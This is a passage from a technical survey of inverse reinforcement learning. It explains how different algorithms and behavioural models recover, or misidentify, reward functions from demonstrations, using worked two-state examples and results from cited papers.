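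The 2008 formula makes rewarding trajectories more probable even when the reward came from luck. Once the driver has taken the risky road, the formula gives the good outcome a probability of 99.995%, although the true chance is 50%. No policy could produce this distribution in the real environment. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) notes more generally that the solution over paths may not split into a policy and the environment's transitions.

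*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits a trajectory's entropy into a part from the environment's transitions and a part from the agent's choices. It recommends causal entropy for random environments because causal entropy keeps only the part from the agent's choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the entropy from transitions as "bonus entropy", which can lead a learned policy to head for the most unpredictable parts of the environment.

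Even two programs that implement the 2008 model may recover different reward functions. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that the published algorithms only approximate the quantities needed for learning, and the original researchers confirmed this. Computing those quantities exactly led to better rewards in the paper's experiments.

### Which mismatches each model tolerates

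No simple model describes a human demonstrator exactly, so it matters how inaccurate a model can be before the algorithm infers the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate represent the demonstrator as a function g that turns the true reward R\* into a policy g(R\*). The algorithm assumes a different function f and finds some reward R with f(R) = g(R\*). The assumed model is robust to this mismatch if every such R is equivalent to R\*, either in the weaker sense of having the same optimal policies or in the stronger sense of ranking all policies the same way. They also require that at least one such R exists for every policy the demonstrator might produce.

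| Assumed model | Mismatches that preserve the optimal policies | Mismatches that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | a different β |
| MCE | a different λ, and others with no simple description | a different λ |

The first entry for the Boltzmann model follows from the algorithm's assumption that the most frequent action is the most valuable. The algorithm therefore identifies the optimal actions whenever the demonstrator takes them most often, whatever causes the mistakes. For example, suppose the earlier demonstrator whose mistakes are unrelated to the reward takes the better of two actions 95% of the time. The algorithm finds the right action, but it also infers that the other action is worse by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, regardless of the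 true difference. Such errors can change the ranking of other policies.

MCE demonstrators don't always meet this condition. In the two-state environment, if the Boltzmann reward from the table above gave 0.1 instead of 0 for moving from B to A, that move would be the only optimal action in B. An MCE demonstrator would still stay in B 63% of the time, so an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that staying is better.

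A wrong β or λ is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If the demonstrator has β = 2 and the algorithm assumes β = 1, the algorithm returns rewards that are twice as large as they should be, up to shaping and redistribution. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this to handle experts who are more or less random than the learner assumes, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the size the learner allows. Skalse and Abate's theorem lets β depend on the reward in any way but requires it to be the same in every state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a driver who is careful at busy junctions and careless at quiet ones, although the algorithm will still identify that driver's optimal actions.

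The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, partly because it implies that every action the demonstrator takes is optimal, even a bad action taken once in a thousand choices. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), ranks the Boltzmann-rational model as the most robust of the three, followed by MCE and then the optimality model.

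### A slightly wrong discount factor

All three models also depend on the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate proved that none of them is robust to even a small error in either. The only exception is an error in the discount factor when actions don't affect the next state.

The two-state environment shows why. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has the original reward and a discount factor of 0.9, but the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.89. The original reward still fits, but so does every reward that shaping *with 0.89* can produce from it. Take Φ(A) = −1,000 and Φ(B) = 0:

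| Reward function | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped with 0.89 | 110 | 1,001 | −890 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.89, going to B is better than going to A by exactly 1 in both states under either reward. With the true factor of 0.9, always going to A is best under the second reward. From A, staying there is worth 110/(1 − 0.9) = 1,100, while moving to B and staying there is worth 1,001 + 0.9 × 10 = 1,010. From B, moving to A and staying there is worth 100, compared with 10 for staying in B.

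The reversal happens because the shaping terms do not fully cancel. Shaping with a discount factor of 0.89 is the same as shaping with 0.9 and adding a reward of −0.01Φ(s') for entering each state s', and Φ can be arbitrarily large. Here the added reward for entering A is 10, which outweighs the demonstrator's preference for B. A discount factor wrong by only a millionth would allow the same reversal with a larger Φ.

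A small mistake in the assumed transition probabilities causes similar errors through successor redistribution. In the taxi example, turning left has an expected reward of 0.5, and the assumed chances of reaching the station and the ring road are 90% and 10%. Rewards of 0.5 − x for the station and 0.5 + 9x for the ring road then fit for any x. If the true chances are 89% and 11%, the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.1x, which can be any number. Skalse and Abate give an example of two rewards on a grid that are indistinguishable when movement is slippery, but when movement is reliable, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

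Small errors in the assumptions can cause large errors in the reward, not just the loss of the exact ranking. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in the reward with STARC distance, which is 0 for two rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for two that rank them in opposite order. They proved that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible. Even a guarantee of 0.5 would be very weak, since almost all pairs of rewards are about that far apart.

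The same paper proves that under the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a bad inferred reward. In the two-state environment, an agent that chooses "go to B" 50.1% of the time in both states wants B, and one that does so 49.9% of the time wants A. The policies are almost identical, but their rewards rank all policies in opposite order. Requiring the rewards to have a fixed size does not help, because shaping can make up most of that size while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

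These results all concern the worst case, where one bad pair of rewards is enough to invalidate a guarantee. An algorithm with an inductive bias towards small numbers would be unlikely to return 1,001 and −890 in the example. Still, the assumptions are hard to get exactly right. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and much behavioural research suggests that people do not discount exponentially.

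### Experiments with simulated human biases

The theorems do not say how large the errors are in typical cases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured them with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward. They changed one part at a time of the equation that defines the optimal value function, which gave eight kinds of departure from rationality:

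- Boltzmann noise
- an illusion of control over chance events
- optimism or pessimism about outcomes
- loss aversion combined with a dulled response to large amounts
- attention to the most intense moment instead of the total
- steep discounting of the future
- planning only a few steps ahead
- hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience is greatest for the near future.

Their first test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The simulated people acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps at a time. The researchers then used exact Bayesian inference to calculate the probability of each reward function, and scored the result by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function.

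An observer who assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, whatever their real bias, often did worse than one who ignored the behaviour. This can happen because log loss is high when the observer gives the true reward a very low probability. An observer who gave all 64 rewards equal probability would have a loss of 4.16, while one who gave the true reward a probability of 1% would have a loss of 4.61. The harm from assuming the wrong model was also much larger than the differences between biases when the observer modelled each one correctly.

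Chan and colleagues illustrate the error with a person on a grid who plans at most four steps ahead. The person goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

An observer with an imperfect model could still avoid most of this harm. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing short-range planning with steep discounting was better than ignoring the demonstrator's short-sightedness.

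When the observer had the correct model of the person, biased people often revealed more about their rewards than rational people did. In the random environments, seven of the eight biases, all but loss aversion, had some strength at which the observer learned more than from a rational person. The researchers found the same in a simulated motorway merge with four possible rewards. An observer who knew nothing would score 1.39 there.

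| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss with the correct model |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing about the reward. The more short-sighted drivers sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when they cared enough about speed. These experiments did not test combinations of biases, which real people presumably have.

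A more recent approach avoids writing down a behavioural model. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples whose rewards were known. They tested it in a grid environment from Shah and colleagues (2019), with six kinds of biased demonstrator and a noisier version of each. After training on 5,000 policies with known rewards, the network's predictions led to nearly the best possible return for every kind. In a robot task of picking up an object and placing it at a goal, the network saw only gestures towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward, while standard imitation methods made no progress.

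This method needs training data from people whose rewards are already known and who behave like the people it will later observe. It also doesn't remove ambiguity. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough training data the prediction converges to the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. If the training examples included both Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators with the 0.8 and 0.5 policy, the network would return a weighted average of their rewards.

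All the simulated people in these studies also followed a fixed policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human suboptimality generally makes this assumption, and it studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. A long recording of such a person mixes early attempts with later skill, so the action frequencies in it need not match the person's policy at any one time.

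### When no reward fits the data

In every case so far, the algorithm could find a reward that reproduces the policy exactly. Skalse and Abate assume this in their theorems because otherwise the result depends on details of the algorithm. For example, if an algorithm assumes a deterministic demonstrator but observes a random one, no reward fits, and the behavioural model alone does not determine what the algorithm returns.

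The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models have the opposite difficulty with a demonstrator who never takes some action, because a probability of zero would require an infinite difference in value. An algorithm that maximises the likelihood of the data can always improve the fit by making the difference larger, so it never reaches a best reward unless a penalty or limit stops it. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to act as if the missing action had a small positive probability. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes deterministic experts from its analysis.

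In practice, a more common reason for a poor fit is that the algorithm considers only some rewards, such as weighted sums of a few features. Suppose that in the two-state environment the reward may depend only on the state the agent enters. Both noisy models then imply that the demonstrator chooses "go to A" equally often in A and in B, so neither can reproduce the probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. The algorithm has to compromise, and its loss function, which is the measure of misfit it minimises, determines how. With β = λ = 1, three reasonable choices give three different limits:

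| What the algorithm minimises | Predicted chance of "go to A" | Reward for entering A minus reward for entering B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on one endless recording | 71% | 0.92 |
| Log loss on single choices, half made in A and half in B | 65% | 0.62 |
| Squared error in the log-odds of "go to A", with A and B weighted equally | 67% | 0.69 |

The first two rows use the same loss function and the same demonstrator. Their results differ because the demonstrator spends 71% of a long recording in A, so its behaviour there gets more weight. When some reward fits exactly, this weighting has no effect in the limit, because the same reward fits best in every state. When no reward fits exactly, minimising log loss selects the reward whose predicted policy is closest to the demonstrator's on average over the visited states, so the recovered reward depends on where the demonstrations happened.

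The three answers in this example differ only in scale, but in other cases the direction of the inferred preference can change too. Suppose a demonstrator stays put 80% of the time in A and 70% of the time in B, perhaps because moving takes effort. The restricted reward cannot represent a penalty for moving. If 90% of the recorded choices come from A, the demonstrator chooses "go to A" 75% of the time overall, and an algorithm that minimises log loss infers a preference for A. If 90% come from B, the demonstrator chooses "go to A" only 35% of the time, and the same algorithm infers a preference for B.

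## How margin-based and Bayesian algorithms choose one reward

An IRL algorithm has to return one reward even when its behavioural model is right and many rewards fit the data exactly. Margin-based algorithms look for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour scores clearly better than the alternatives. Bayesian algorithms start with a probability distribution over rewards, update it on the data, and report either the average reward or the most probable one.

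### A demonstrator who always goes to A

This example returns to the two-state environment, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward at each step that depends only on the agent's current state. A reward function is then a pair of numbers, (R(A), R(B)), each between −1 and 1. The demonstrator always goes to A from either state, and the observer assumes that this is optimal.

Staying in A for ever is worth 10R(A). Starting in B and then going to A is worth R(B) + 9R(A). Going to A is optimal exactly when 10R(A) ≥ R(B) + 9R(A), which simplifies to

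R(A) ≥ R(B).

Unlimited recordings show only that the pair of rewards satisfies this condition. The pairs that satisfy it fill half of the square of possible rewards, a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1).

With two states, any two reward functions that set R(A) above R(B) differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor, so they rank all policies the same way. The only answer that changes this ranking is a tie, R(A) = R(B).

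### Ng and Russell's linear programme

For a fully known policy, Ng and Russell chose the reward that makes any departure from the demonstrator's actions as costly as possible, minus a penalty on large rewards. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the problem as

maximise Σ (value of the next state under the demonstrator's action − the same for the best other action) − λ Σ |R(s)|,

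where both sums run over the states. The demonstrator's action must be optimal everywhere and no reward may exceed a fixed size. The sum of absolute values is called an L1 penalty, and it favours rewards that are zero in most states.

In the example, A is worth R(A) − R(B) more than B, and this difference counts once for each of the two states. The programme therefore maximises

2(R(A) − R(B)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

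Raising R(A) from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.2 to the first term and increases the penalty by 0.1λ. Lowering R(B) from 0 to −0.1 has the same effect. If λ is below 2, both changes increase the objective until the rewards reach their limits, so the programme returns (1, −1). If λ is above 2, both changes reduce the objective, so the programme returns (0, 0), which makes every behaviour optimal. If λ is 2, every pair with R(A) ≥ 0 ≥ R(B) is equally good.

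Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has such a critical weight, and give a formula for it. The usual advice is to set λ just below that weight, which gives the simplest nonzero reward. Vaidyanath repeats this advice in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of Ng and Russell's paper.

The limits on the rewards also affect which reward is chosen. Zhu and colleagues tell users to set the limit to any positive number, because it changes only the scale. A limit of 100 would turn (1, −1) into (100, −100). One of the two programs in their note allows negative rewards and would return (1, −1) in the example. The other, which searches for λ automatically, requires rewards of at least zero and would return (1, 0).

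They also tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid with the optimal policy fully known, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means identical up to a positive scale factor and random rewards score about 0. The two rewards led to the same action in 94% of states. Since the constraints make the demonstrator's action optimal in every state, the differences in the other 6% presumably come from ties or rounding errors.

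### Abbeel and Ng's feature matching

Abbeel and Ng write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For a policy π, let μ(π) be the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects, so that the policy's value is w·μ(π). The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick a policy at random.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy tried so far by the largest margin.
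3. Compute an optimal policy for those weights and add it to the list.
4. Repeat until the margin is close to zero.

In the example, let one feature mark A and the other mark B. The discounted visits after the first step add up to 9, and all of the demonstrator's are to A. If the randomly chosen first policy always goes to B, the demonstrator's totals minus the policy's are (9, −9). Scaling this difference to length 1 gives the weights (0.71, −0.71). A first policy that chooses A or B with equal probability would give a difference of (4.5, −4.5) and therefore the same weights.

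The optimal policy for these weights always goes to A, which matches the demonstrator, so the algorithm stops. In a simpler version that Abbeel and Ng also describe, the weights are the remaining difference between the demonstrator's totals and the learner's. After a perfect match, the difference is (0, 0), so the informative reward is the one from the previous round.

### Maximum margin planning

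Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, designed their method for mobile robots, whose engineers otherwise set the costs of different kinds of terrain by hand. It looks for the smallest weights under which the demonstrator beats every other policy by a margin that depends on how bad that policy is:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w·μ(demonstrator) ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π.

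The designer chooses the loss L(π), which measures how far π departs from the demonstration. A natural choice is the number of states that π visits and the demonstrator does not. The full method also allows violations of the constraints but penalizes them, to accommodate demonstrators who are not quite optimal.

Suppose recordings start in A and the loss is the discounted number of visits to B. For a policy whose discounted number of visits to B is x, the constraint is x(w_A − w_B) ≥ x, so w_A − w_B must be at least 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are (0.5, −0.5). Doubling the loss would double the weights to (1, −1).

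Ratliff and colleagues suggest several ways to build in prior knowledge. A designer can mark some actions as especially bad in the loss, require one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another, or penalise the distance from an initial guess instead of from zero. Each option changes the reward that the method returns, even if the demonstrations stay the same.

### Bayesian IRL and posteriors that stop narrowing

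Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that typical data contain too little information to single out one reward, so an algorithm should work out a probability for each. It starts from a prior, which expresses what the observer believes before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour under each reward:

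P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) × P(R).

The result is called the posterior. Suppose the prior in the example is uniform over the square and the observer assumes the agent acts optimally. The agent would then go to A under every reward inside the triangle and do the opposite under every reward outside it. The posterior is therefore uniform over the triangle, and its mean is the triangle's centre of gravity, (1/3, −1/3).

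A single recorded choice produces this posterior, lowering the standard deviation of R(A) from 0.58 to 0.47. A million more choices leave it at 0.47 because all the remaining rewards predict them equally well.

Other priors give different answers. A Gaussian prior centred on (0, 0) makes (0, 0) the most probable reward, because that point lies on the edge of the triangle. Requiring that going to A be strictly better excludes that point, but not points arbitrarily close to it. If the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 and the rewards are unbounded, the posterior mean is (0.56, −0.56). The same prior and data therefore produce a tie if the observer reports the most probable reward, and a clear preference if the observer reports the mean. A Gaussian prior centred on a reward that already fits the data, such as (0.3, 0.1), makes that reward the most probable.

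Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann-rational likelihood. With β = 1, a demonstrator for whom R(A) exceeds R(B) by 1 goes to A 71% of the time. Unlimited data from this demonstrator reveal the difference of 1, but every pair (R(A), R(B)) on the line segment from (0, −1) to (1, 0) remains possible. Under a uniform prior, the posterior converges to a uniform distribution on that segment, with mean (0.5, −0.5).

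If the demonstrator always goes to A, the posterior concentrates at (1, −1), where the rewards differ by as much as the prior allows. Even with those rewards, the model assigns going to A a probability of only 86%.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend reporting the posterior mean as the single reward, since it has the smallest expected squared error. They also prove that the policy optimal for the mean reward loses the least value on average over the posterior. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the posterior mean. This is a good argument for the mean if the prior is reasonable and the goal is to act well in the same environment.

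### A third state whose rank the data do not reveal

We can now add a state C. The agent can go from any state to any other, and the demonstrator always goes to A from all three. The data require R(A) ≥ R(B) and R(A) ≥ R(C). They contain no information about whether B is better than C, because the demonstrator leaves both for A immediately.

| Algorithm and setting | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
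| Linear programme, λ = 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear programme, λ = 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature matching, first policy always goes to B | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Feature matching, first policy always goes to C | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Maximum margin planning, equal losses for B and C | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Maximum margin planning, double loss for B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior, optimality model | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
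| Most probable reward, Gaussian prior centred on zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linear programme compares A only with the better of B and C. Widening that gap requires lowering the rewards of both B and C, which incurs the penalty twice, so for λ between 1.5 and 3 the programme leaves both at zero. At every λ except the critical values, it gives B and C equal rewards, which implies that the demonstrator values them equally, though no recording supports this.

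In feature matching, how the learned reward ranks B and C depends on the random first policy. If that policy always goes to B, a penalty on B is enough to distinguish it from the demonstrator's policy, and the algorithm stops before trying a policy that goes to C.

In maximum margin planning, the designer specifies how bad each mistake is, and this determines which reward the algorithm chooses. If the designer counts a visit to B as twice as bad a mistake as a visit to C, the learned reward ranks B below C, and a reader could mistake the designer's opinion for the demonstrator's preference.

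The Bayesian posterior shows the uncertainty more clearly, since under a uniform prior it assigns a 50% probability to each order of B and C, however long the recordings are. The posterior mean loses this information because it gives B and C equal rewards, although an exact tie has zero probability under the posterior. A prior that favours C would keep C ranked above B however much data was added.

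Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, prove a similar point with a single choice among three options. A reward of 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for the other two explains the expert perfectly, even if one of those two is far worse than the other. They also ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on a 16-by-16 grid where even-numbered rows were better than odd-numbered ones, but the optimal policy did not reveal this. The learned policy did not reflect the difference between the rows. The learned reward also varied much more than the reward from their own method, which they attribute to the random initial policy.

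### Earlier algorithms as one Bayesian calculation

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most of the algorithms of the time perform the same kind of calculation. Each can be written as a search for the most probable reward, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate:

R_MAP = argmax [βf(data; R) + log P(R)].

The function f measures how well a reward fits the behaviour, and β sets how much that fit counts against the prior.

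| Algorithm | What f rewards | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's version for recorded trajectories | a demonstrator's return close to the best possible under R | uniform |
| Maximum margin planning without its loss | the same, sometimes squared | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method | a learned policy that matches or beats the demonstrator on every feature | uniform |
| Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching | predicted action probabilities close to the observed ones | uniform |
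| 2008 maximum entropy model | a high probability for the recorded trajectories | uniform |

Ramachandran and Amir had already linked the linear programme for a known policy to a Laplacian prior, whose logarithm falls in proportion to |R| and so acts like the L1 penalty. The match is only approximate, because with a Boltzmann-rational likelihood the difference between R(A) and R(B) would grow smoothly as the prior weakened, whereas in the linear programme it jumps from 0 to 2 as the penalty weakens.

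The common formula helps explain why two algorithms choose different rewards. If they use different functions f, different rewards may fit best under each, as happens with algorithms that have different behavioural models. If they share f, the same rewards fit best under both, but different priors lead them to choose differently among those rewards.

The theorem also shows when an algorithm's objective does not determine a single reward. For Ng and Russell's version, f is zero for every reward that makes the demonstrator optimal and negative for all others. With a uniform prior, all the compatible rewards, including the zero reward, tie for the highest posterior probability, so the result depends on where the search starts and how it proceeds. Maximum margin planning without its loss has no such tie because the Gaussian prior favors the zero reward. The full method avoids the zero reward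 because it includes the loss, which the theorem leaves out.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, each new observation adds a term to the log-likelihood, so the prior matters less as recordings accumulate, but only for differences between rewards that the data can detect. In the first two rows of the table, f depends instead on the demonstrator's average return, which stays about the same size however many recordings go into it. The prior therefore keeps its full influence there unless someone raises β.

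### Mean or most probable reward

Choi and Kim prefer the most probable reward to the mean, because the mean also averages over rewards that contradict the data. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in the others, so the first action is best in every state.

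The observer sees the optimal action in every state and has to estimate the rewards at the two ends. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the posterior mean reward makes the wrong action optimal in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean makes the wrong action optimal in the two leftmost states. The most probable reward gives the right policy with both priors.

This failure can occur because the Boltzmann-rational likelihood gives some probability to rewards that contradict the data. It could not occur under the optimality model, because the compatible rewards form a convex set, which always contains the average of its points. More data should also make the contradictory rewards less probable.

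Choi and Kim then compared algorithms on grids, using ten recordings of 50 steps each. The table gives results for a 24-by-24 grid with 36 features. "Gaussian" means the distribution from which they drew the true weights.

| Algorithm | Distance from true weights | Value lost by the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |
| Policy matching (plain gradient) | 3.77 | 0.15 |
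| 2008 maximum entropy model | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Most probable reward, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Most probable reward, Gaussian prior | 0.83 | 0.16 |

How close a method's weights came to the true weights had little to do with how good its policy was. Maximum margin planning came close to the true weights but produced by far the worst policy, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of data. The maximum entropy model's weights were furthest from the true ones, yet its policy was nearly as good as the demonstrator's. The methods whose weights were close to the true ones all used a Gaussian prior, so much of their accuracy came from information a real observer would lack.

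Choi and Kim say that the most probable reward consistently beat the mean on both measures. Their results support this for the Gaussian prior, but with the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four settings where they computed both.

In a car-racing task, the true reward weights were 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for high speed on the track. With the same prior and likelihood, the posterior mean gave speed a weight of 0.32 and the most probable reward gave it 0.29, both about three times the true value. Too much weight on speed rewards the car for driving on instead of finishing, so even the small difference between the estimates affected how long it took to reach the goal. The expert took 20 steps, the policy from the most probable reward took 25, and the policy from the mean took 33.

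Choi and Kim (2015) report in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that accuracy is sensitive to the parameters the user sets. They reduce the influence of the prior by giving its parameters a prior of their own. The user still chooses this second prior, although a poor choice there probably does less harm.

### Choosing by the gap over a baseline

A recent method picks a reward by comparing the demonstrators with a policy known to be bad. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with several imperfect demonstrators and an upper limit on how far each falls short of optimal. They keep only the rewards that respect every limit, and from these they choose

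argmax r·(d_demonstrators − d_baseline),

where d lists how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The result is the reward under which the average demonstrator earns most compared with the baseline. Rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1, which fixes the scale. The baseline can be a random policy or, for a language model, the model before fine-tuning. A constant reward cannot win if any fitting reward favours the demonstrators, because it gives them no advantage over the baseline.

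The choice of baseline can change which reward the method chooses. Suppose a single optimal demonstrator in the two-state environment starts in A and alternates between the states forever, and the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. The move from A to B then makes up 53% of its discounted steps, and the move from B to A makes up the other 47%. If the baseline always goes to A, it stays there and makes neither move, so the method puts the whole reward on the more frequent one, from A to B. If the baseline always goes to B, it makes the move from A to B once, which accounts for 10% of its discounted steps. The difference between demonstrator and baseline for that move falls to 43 percentage points, below the 47 for the move from B to A, so the method puts the whole reward on the move from B to A instead, although alternating is optimal under both rewards.

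Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can share the largest gap, in which case the reward returned depends on the solver. They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts and up to 20 demonstrators, each of whom knew one shortcut. With all 20 demonstrators, the truly optimal policy's return under the learned reward was on average 0.043 below the best possible, compared with 0.550 for a maximum entropy method. A constant reward would score zero, the best possible result on this measure, so the test shows that the learned reward nearly fits optimal behaviour but provides little evidence about how the method chooses among rewards that do.

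## How entropy-based, adversarial and Q-function algorithms choose one reward

Margin-based and Bayesian algorithms choose among the rewards that fit the data through an explicit penalty, loss or prior. Many later algorithms, most of which build on the MCE model, have no such term, or have one whose effect on the reward is easy to overlook. The reward they choose depends on the features, the starting point, the form of the neural network or the way they measure misfit.

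### Three rewards for one demonstrator

Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state environment goes to A 80% of the time from both states. The discount factor is 0.9, and λ, the weight on randomness, is 1. The formula of Cao and colleagues then gives a fitting reward for every choice of v(A) and v(B):

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.9v(s').

Three of these rewards matter here because common algorithms return them.

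| Reward | v(A) | v(B) | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Smallest-norm | 9.51 | 8.82 | 0.73 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.73 |
| State-only | 9.93 | 8.39 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The log-policy reward depends only on the action, and the state-only reward depends only on the current state. The behaviour determines only the difference R(A) − R(B) = 1.54 in the state-only reward, so adding the same constant to both values would fit equally well. The norm of a reward, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 2.30 for the first row, 1.03 for the second and 1.54 for the third.

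All three fit exactly, as any reward from the formula does. Under each, going to A is worth 1.39 (the logarithm of 0.8/0.2) more than going to B in both states.

### The gradient of the MCE likelihood

An algorithm that fits the MCE model by maximum likelihood looks for the reward under which the demonstrator's choices are most probable. With λ = 1, the logarithm of a choice probability is Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + γE[V(s')]. When the algorithm adds these terms along a recording, counting later steps for less, all the values cancel except the first:

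L = E[Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − E[V(s₀)],

where the first two expectations run over the demonstrations. The fit is therefore the demonstrator's return minus the highest total, entropy included, that any agent could expect under that reward.

Raising r(s, a) slightly raises the first term in proportion to how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s. It raises the second in proportion to how often the predicted agent does so. The gradient is the difference:

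∂L/∂r(s, a) = demonstrated visits − predicted visits,

with later visits discounted. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s, a), the gradient with respect to w is the demonstrated feature counts minus the predicted ones. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, derive the same formula for neural networks, where the derivatives of the reward with respect to the network's parameters take the place of the features.

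Suppose every recording in the example starts in A and the algorithm starts from a reward of zero, so it predicts that both actions are equally likely in each state.

| Discounted visits | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 6.56 | 1.64 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Predicted | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Gradient | 3.81 | −1.11 | −0.81 | −1.89 |

When in B, the demonstrator usually goes to A. The first step still lowers the reward for this move, because the demonstrator is in B much less often than the zero reward predicts. Later steps correct this.

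For linear rewards, every local maximum of L is a global maximum. V(s₀) is convex because it is the maximum, over policies, of quantities that are linear in the reward, and subtracting it makes L concave. Sufficiently small gradient steps therefore reach a best fit, but several rewards may fit equally well.

### When features determine the reward

Ziebart's causal entropy method restricts the reward to a weighted sum of features, which can remove the ambiguity. If two sets of weights both fit exactly, their rewards differ by a shaping term, and this difference is also a weighted sum of the features. So if the only such sum that equals a shaping term is the one with all weights zero, at most one set of weights can fit exactly.

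If the only feature in the example is 1 when the agent goes to A and 0 otherwise, its weight must be 1.39. If the only feature is instead 1 when the agent is currently in A, its weight must be 1.54. These are different rewards, but each feature set allows only one, so a researcher who tried only one set would see no sign of ambiguity.

With both features together, the weights are no longer unique. Any pair that satisfies

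w(going to A) + 0.9w(being in A) = 1.39

fits exactly. An agent that goes to A now will be in A one step later, so the two features describe the same event at different times. A weight of 0.9 on going to A and −1 on being in A equals shaping with Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = 0. A taxi model with one feature for the current distance to the destination and another for the distance after the next move would have the same problem. So would any model with a constant feature, if the process never ends.

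### What gradient ascent does with the remaining freedom

A tabular reward has a separate number for every state-action pair, so it removes none of the shaping ambiguity. Plain gradient ascent still ends at a predictable reward among those compatible with the data.

Shaping doesn't change the policy, so it doesn't change the likelihood. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states as a lemma that the objective is flat along every shaping direction. A gradient points where a function rises fastest, so it is perpendicular to every direction in which the function is flat.

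The visit counts lead to the same conclusion. For any function Φ of the state and any policy,

Σ visits(s, a) × (Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')]) = E[Φ(s₀)],

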